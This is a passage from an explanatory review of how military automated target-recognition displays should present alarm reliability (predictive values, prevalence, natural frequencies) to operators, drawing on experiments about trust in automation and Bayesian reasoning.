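Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had a better result with overall accuracy. In *Application of a system-wide trust strategy when supervising multiple autonomous agents*, participants supervised four drones whose target recognition software labelled targets as enemy or friendly. Du and colleagues report that participants who knew how often the software was correct used the software more sensibly and performed better. The accuracy group in Du's own experiment also did well.

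Overall accuracy is a reasonable substitute for positive predictive value when targets are common. If half of all contacts are enemies and the software is equally good at recognising both kinds, the two measures are equal. At Du's 30% prevalence, the weaker detector had an accuracy of 74% but a positive predictive value of 54%. The launcher software classifies 19,896 of 20,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 99.5%, yet 86% of its alarms are false. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate on the same vehicles. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from these experiments that overall accuracy is safe to display where targets are rare.

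### When most alarms are false

None of these experiments is known to have used targets as rare as one in 100. In Du's experiment, three in ten trials contained a threat. Neither Bryant's report nor Du's review gives the prevalence for the two rifle experiments, the sonar task or the four drones. The rifle and sonar tasks probably had far more targets than one in 100, since at that rate a participant would need 2,000 trials to see 20 targets.

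Du and colleagues expect predictive values to be even more useful when targets are rarer, because the system would be silent most of the time and operators would save more effort by trusting the silence. They would be right about their own weaker detector. At one threat in 100, its silence would be correct 99.8% of the time, while the hit-rate group's screen would still show a correct rejection rate of 69%. But that detector raises an alarm on 31% of harmless scenes, so no one would use it to search for rare targets. For the launcher software, the three displays would look like this:

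| Shown on screen | Figure for an alarm | Figure for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 14% | 99.98% |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 80% | 99.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |

All of these displays make the absence of an alarm look safe, so the effect that Du and colleagues found most clearly would probably almost disappear. The displays differ in what they show for alarms, and the experiment was too small to determine how people respond to those. If people take the displayed figure at face value, showing 14% rather than 80% could determine whether an operator looks again or reports a launcher. The case for displaying the predictive value of a launcher alarm therefore depends more on the arithmetic, and on the suspicion that people mistake the hit rate for the probability that an alarm is correct, than on any measured change in how they treat alarms.

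The predictive values also differ. Du's students saw none lower than 54%, and Wang's participants saw 67% or 80%, so the alarm, or the "unknown", was always more likely right than wrong. An operator in the region with 20 launchers would see a red box next to a figure meaning that the box was probably wrong.

Some operators who see a low predictive value might check every alarm, as they should, but others might stop checking. Schuler's students came to reject a third of alarms without checking them when only 18% were true, and they had to discover that low rate for themselves. A crew that read "14%" on the first morning might start rejecting alarms sooner and miss launchers that the software had found. The display may need to include a recommended action with the figure, for instance that anything above 1% deserves a second look and nothing below 90% justifies a strike.

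Newer military experiments do not settle this either. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people in an F-16 simulator and varied the accuracy of the recommendations they received about enemy tracks. Like the aviators' experiment, this one did not repeat Du's comparison between kinds of figure.

An experimenter could test a display of low predictive values without needing a rare target, because operators judge mostly alarms. The experiment could leave out the thousands of contacts that raise no alarm and show each participant 100 alarms, 14 of them real. The intrusion-alarm study similarly used seven real threats among 50 alarms. Half the participants would see "14%" beside each alarm, and the other half would see the usual score of 0.95. Neither group would get feedback. The experimenter would count separately how many alarms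 participants checked, dismissed without checking, and reported as targets.

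## Displays that show prevalence, frequencies or a corrected probability

A predictive value leaves the operator nothing to calculate, but it is an average over all alarms. A designer could instead show the prevalence and leave the calculation to the operator, show how many past alarms were real, or correct each contact's score separately.

### Three screens for one alarm

Suppose engineers calibrated the launcher software's scores on a test in which half the contacts were launchers, and the software now gives a vehicle a score of 0.95. The table shows what an operator would see in the region with 20 launchers and in the one with 2,000.

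| Design | 20 launchers | 2,000 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence beside the score | 0.95, 1 in 1,000 here | 0.95, 1 in 10 here |
| Counts of past alarms | Of 116 such alarms, 16 were launchers | Of 1,690 such alarms, 1,600 were launchers |
| Corrected score | 2% | 68% |

The 16 in 116 and the 2% are both correct. The counts cover every alarm scored 0.9 or more, including a few near 1 that are much stronger evidence, while the corrected score applies only to contacts scored 0.95. A designer could narrow the gap by splitting the counts into score bands, like the graded alarms described earlier.

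An operator who is shown the prevalence still has to combine it with the score. For a score of 0.95 and a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, Bayes' rule gives 2%, but to apply it correctly the operator must know that the score assumes an even mix. Showing the prevalence could still help. An operator who gave it half its proper weight (by taking the square root of the prior odds, as before) would arrive at 38%. That estimate is poor, but it leads to the right decision under the penalties assumed earlier, because 38% and 2% both justify a second look and neither justifies a strike.

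### Why counts are easier

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) describes a hypothetical old doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, of whom 10 had a new disease. Eight of those 10 showed a symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When another patient arrives with the symptom, she can work out the chance of disease from two numbers, as 8 / (8 + 95), or about 8%.

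A medical student with a textbook starts from a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm probability of 9.6%. The student subtracts the base rate from 1, multiplies two pairs of fractions, adds the products and divides. The doctor does one addition and one division, both with whole numbers. She can also forget that only 10 people in 1,000 had the disease, because her counts already reflect how rare the disease is. She saw so many healthy people with the symptom because few people had the disease. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage conclude that ignoring the base rate is perfectly rational for someone with counts like hers.

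This works only if the counts come from cases as they occurred. After a test on 200 launchers and 200 other vehicles, "of 161 alarms, 160 were launchers" could be an accurate count, but it would reflect the test's base rate, not the region's. Psychologists reserve the term "natural frequencies" for counts that keep the real base rate. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) blames loose use of the term for a contradiction in medical research. One review found that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, but an article published the same year called them a poor format.

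Counts also show how many alarms a percentage is based on, which the percentage alone does not. Two launchers in 14 alarms and 16 in 116 both come to about 14%, but the first is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 40%, and the second with a rate from about 9% to 21%.

That advantage disappears if nobody counted actual cases. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, distinguish frequencies that someone has sampled from frequencies that someone expects in the long run. An engineer can calculate 16 in 116 from test results and an estimate of prevalence without identifying any flagged vehicles. The accurate wording is then "we expect 16 of 116 such alarms to be launchers", since "were launchers" implies that somebody checked.

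### How much they help

For *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors in Munich and Düsseldorf to work out the positive predictive values of four medical tests. The doctors were right in 10% of cases when the information was given as probabilities and in 46% when it was given as natural frequencies. In a reply to critics, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that the improvement appeared in all four problems.

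Medical students also improved, from 7% to 45%, in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, which included problems with two or three pieces of evidence. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports a smaller rise among managers, from 20% to 39%.

The average across the literature is lower. Weber and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, in which 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. When Weber and colleagues asked participants to write down their working, many had converted the natural frequencies back into probabilities and then got stuck in the harder formula. They suspect this habit comes from school, because German textbooks teach students to treat such problems as exercises in probability. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman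 and Liu, 2009) tested 342 students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly the highly numerate.

Time is a further obstacle for an operator, because a vehicle could leave the picture before the operator works out the probability. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* compared written problems with tree diagrams, which split a population into branches such as ill and healthy. Correct answers rose from 6% with written probabilities to 60% with a tree of natural frequencies. Even with that tree, the median time per problem was almost three minutes, and the other versions took between four and a half and five.

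Almost all this evidence comes from people who had to calculate a predictive value from other numbers. A display that reads "Of 116 such alarms, 16 were launchers" or "14%" removes nearly all of that work. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an early report on a meta-analysis, found that natural frequencies had a smaller advantage when a problem supplied only the figures needed for the last step of the calculation. The rise from 10% to 46% among doctors is therefore a good argument for doing the calculation in advance, but a much weaker one for showing the result as a count instead of a percentage.

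A percentage may suit the operator's question better than a frequency such as "16 of 116". *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* looked at problems that gave people data on a sample of one size and asked about a sample of another size. People did better when asked for a probability than when asked for a count. An operator who has seven alarms on the screen and is shown "16 of 116" must likewise apply data from one sample size to another.

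### Why they help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explain the benefit by evolution. People and animals learned about the world by meeting events one at a time, so the mind should handle counts better than percentages, which came into common use only in the 19th century. They compare the mind to a pocket calculator that can multiply but is designed for Arabic numerals, so it would fail if somebody entered binary numbers. Psychologists call this evolutionary explanation the ecological rationality account.

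The rival "nested sets" explanation is that counts help because they make clear which group is part of which. The 16 launchers are among the 116 alarms, which come from the 20,000 vehicles. If this explanation is right, a percentage or a drawing should work just as well when it makes the same structure clear.

Several experiments favour the nested-sets explanation. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, review work by Miroslav Sirota and colleagues, who made a diagram's icons more realistic without changing anything else. This did not improve performance, though it should have if diagrams work by resembling objects that people could have counted. Sirota's group also taught students with diagrams, using the language of chance for some and frequencies for others. Both groups got 64% to 74% correct, and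 about 55% a week later. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* (2014), analytical thinkers did better with both formats, which the theory that people have a natural ability to reason with counts does not easily explain.

Defenders of the ecological account reply that critics often tested frequencies that were not natural frequencies, and that the original theory included the relation between sets and subsets. To that extent, the two sides disagree more about who deserves credit than about what they predict. Fenwick and colleagues treat the accounts as complementary and would rather study how people become good at such problems.

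The accounts differ about percentages shown inside a clear picture, such as a bar for all alarms with 14% of its length shaded. The best evidence comes from advanced medical students who worked with diagrams that already contained every number. Fenwick and colleagues report that the students solved 73% and 70% of the problems when two types of diagram showed probabilities, and 80% when the diagrams showed natural frequencies. These students already knew what a predictive value was, so counts might help a crew without that background more. But a designer who draws the sets properly probably loses little by using percentages.

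### Teaching crews to do it themselves

Training could help most when the prevalence has changed but the figure on the screen has not been updated. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly worked out what a positive mammogram meant from probabilities. After they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could do it.

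People's skill at calculating a corrected probability can fade after training, though less if they learn to draw the frequencies. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which some people learned to insert numbers into Bayes' rule and others learned to build a grid or tree of frequencies. After training, the rule group got about 60% of answers correct and the frequency group got 75% to 90%. Five weeks later, the rule group had dropped to around 20%, while the frequency group remained accurate. Medical students who took a one-hour class showed a similar gap after two months, with 47% correct in the frequency group and 16% in the rule group.

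Training in the formula can also work, however. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer offered a reward for remembering, people trained in the rule kept their accuracy at about 70%, and some admitted practising. In a study of South Korean medical students, both kinds of training led to about 86% correct, and students who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. The drop to 20% may therefore have more to do with the volunteers having no reward than with Bayes' rule, and an air force can order its crews to practise.

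The count of true and false alarms for the launcher software fits on a card. If intelligence reports 200 launchers the next week instead of 20, the crew redoes the count and gets 160 true alarms and about 99 false ones. The predictive value rises from 14% to 62%.

### Percentages, frequencies or nothing

Schuler tested whether the format of predictive values matters to people who are busy with something else. He used the same drone task, with 78 students in three groups of 26. One group saw the predictive values as percentages, another saw them as frequencies, and the third saw neither. Half of the 100 trials contained a threat. An alarm was right 67% of the time and silence 75% of the time, and students got feedback after every trial.

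| Shown on screen | Alarms accepted unchecked, first and last quarter | Alarms dismissed unchecked, first and last quarter | Silence accepted unchecked, first and last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33%, 55% | 2%, 2% | 28%, 42% |
| Percentages | 30%, 57% | 4%, 4% | 29%, 51% |
| Frequencies | 27%, 55% | 7%, 6% | 48%, 54% |

All three groups came to accept just over half the alarms without checking, and neither this rate nor their total scores differed significantly between groups. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's explanation would predict this, since frequencies save steps in a calculation and these students had nothing to calculate.

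Students in the frequency group did dismiss more alarms without looking, about three of their 60 compared with one in the group shown no such information. Since two in three alarms were real, dismissing them was usually a mistake. The evidence is thin, because the difference among the three groups only just reached significance and the data for the group shown no information came from Schuler's earlier experiment.

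Seeing frequencies also seemed to make students more willing to trust silence. By the last quarter, 10 of the 26 students in the frequency group accepted almost every silence unchecked, compared with 5 in the percentage group and 4 in the group that saw nothing. Schuler reports a highly significant difference, but his test values match a calculation that adds up all four quarters and so counts each student four times. In the last quarter alone, the difference between 10 and 4 students could well be due to chance.

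Feedback every ten seconds and targets in half the trials made it hard for any display to prove useful in this experiment. Schuler also chose a predictive value close to the point at which people switch between checking alarms and accepting them, so even students who understood the figure could reasonably have been unsure how to act on it.

### A threat estimate above a soldier's head

Gardony and colleagues tested a display on active-duty soldiers, who might one day use it in their job. They recruited 36 soldiers and analysed data from 29, after excluding the others for reasons such as discomfort, very poor performance and drowsiness. In virtual reality, a figure in uniform walked towards the participant along a street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for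 a civilian. Some uniforms showed one side's pattern clearly, and others blended the two.

Every figure had a box around it. In one part of the session, the box appeared alone. In the others, a threat estimate appeared above it as either a filling bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate updated ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. Gardony and colleagues expected both displays to reduce errors, and the dots to reduce them more, because people often understand "8 out of 10" better than "80%". They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate.

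The displays may have changed which errors the soldiers made. When clearly marked figures started nearby and soldiers saw only the box, 10% of their "enemy" answers and 34% of their "friend" answers were wrong. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution about answering "enemy" to military training, which teaches soldiers to avoid shooting their own side. For clearly marked figures that started farther away, the caution persisted with the box alone but disappeared with the bar and with the dots. The share of "enemy" answers about these distant figures that were wrong was 18% with the box alone and 33% with the dots.

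That is almost twice the share of mistaken "enemy" answers, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely (6% to 34% and 20% to 47%). The published analysis compares "enemy" with "friend" answers under each display and does not directly test whether the displays differed. If the effect is real, it is worrying because the soldiers seem to have relied on the estimate most when the figure was far away, which was also when the estimate was least accurate.

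The display did not account for how common enemies were. When enemies are rare, the soldiers' caution helps make up for the missing base rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 approaching soldiers are enemies. A cautious observer who identifies 16 of the enemies and mistakes 2% of the friends for enemies is right about 45% of the time when calling "enemy". A bolder observer who identifies 18 but mistakes 6% of the friends is right only about 23% of the time.

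Ten dots are also too coarse for rare targets. The display rounded to the nearest tenth, so a launcher alarm at 14% would get one dot. A contact at 2% and a vehicle picked at random, with a 0.1% chance of being a launcher, would both get none, although only the contact is worth a second look.

### When the prevalence is wrong or out of date

A display can use a rough estimate of prevalence even when nobody knows the exact figure. A raw score also has a base rate built in, and a rough estimate of 1 in 1,000 is far closer to the truth than an even mix. The screen can also show the corrected probability as a range, such as 7% to 24% for an estimate of 10 to 40 launchers.

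An outdated figure is more dangerous, particularly when targets have become more common. If 2,000 launchers move into a region where the software still assumes 20, it will show 2% for a contact that has a 68% chance of being a launcher. A change that large would show in the number of alarms, which would rise from 116 to about 1,690. But if the number of launchers only doubled to 40, there would be about 16 more alarms, and the count can vary by more than that by chance.

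The three designs go out of date in different ways. Operators can most easily question a prevalence shown beside the score, especially if it has a date and an area ("1 in 1,000, whole region, 3 October"). A corrected score hides the assumed prevalence unless the operator can display it. A running count of past alarms seems the most reliable but adapts slowly. After crews had destroyed 16 of the 20 launchers, the screen would show 19 launchers in 219 alarms over two scans, or 9%, when the latest scan gave 3%. Counting only recent alarms would fix this but leave fewer cases to count.

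### Discounting twice

Operators who know that launchers are rare may see a corrected probability of 14%, think it is too high for such a quiet region, and lower it again. If they applied the full prior odds a second time, they would put the chance at about 1 in 6,000. Even if they gave the prior odds half weight the second time, they would put it at 0.5%. That is below the 1% needed to justify a second look, so they would wrongly ignore the alarm.

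Crews trained to adjust a raw score for prevalence will be tempted to adjust a score that the software has already corrected, particularly after an update that changes the number but not its place on the screen. This mistake may be uncommon among novices, because most people give base rates too little weight. An analyst at headquarters who receives the figure in a message has even less information about whether it has been corrected.

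A display that shows both the prevalence and the corrected score could make double discounting worse, because the operator might adjust the score for prevalence again. One remedy is to show them as two steps, for example "before the alarm, 1 in 1,000; after it, 1 in 7". Counts may be safer still, because "of 116 such alarms here, 16 were launchers" refers to alarms in this region and gives the operator no obvious way to adjust again. That is a guess from the wording, since neither Schuler nor Gardony and colleagues measured double discounting.

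### Low numbers and ignored alarms

Schuler's frequency group gives a slight hint that showing predictive values makes people more willing to ignore alarms, and his reanalysis of the experiment by Du and colleagues gives another. With the weaker detector, whose alarms were right 54% of the time, students who saw the predictive values dismissed 8% of alarms unchecked in the first half and 9% in the second. The other two groups dismissed between 2% and 4%. Across both detectors, the difference fell just short of significance.

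Hiding a low figure would not keep people from dismissing alarms for long, since the students in Schuler's earlier experiment learned to dismiss poor alarms without seeing a figure. A crew in the field might do the same if it found out what the flagged vehicles were, and without the figure it would have no guidance about whether to keep checking.

A low figure may discourage people less when the screen presents it as work to do. A predictive value of 14% means a crew will find about one launcher for every seven alarms it checks. If each check takes three minutes, checking all 116 alarms would take nearly six hours, and a drone may not have that long. The crew then needs to know which alarms to check first, which a single figure for all of them doesn't show.

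A crew can use corrected scores, or counts split into bands, to rank the alarms. Without look-alikes, a crew with time for 22 checks would find 12 launchers by checking the alarms scored 0.97 or more, compared with about three if it chose alarms at random. With crane lorries on the roads, 61 alarms score 0.97 or more and only 12 of them are launchers, so a crew that checked 22 of those 61 at random would find about four.
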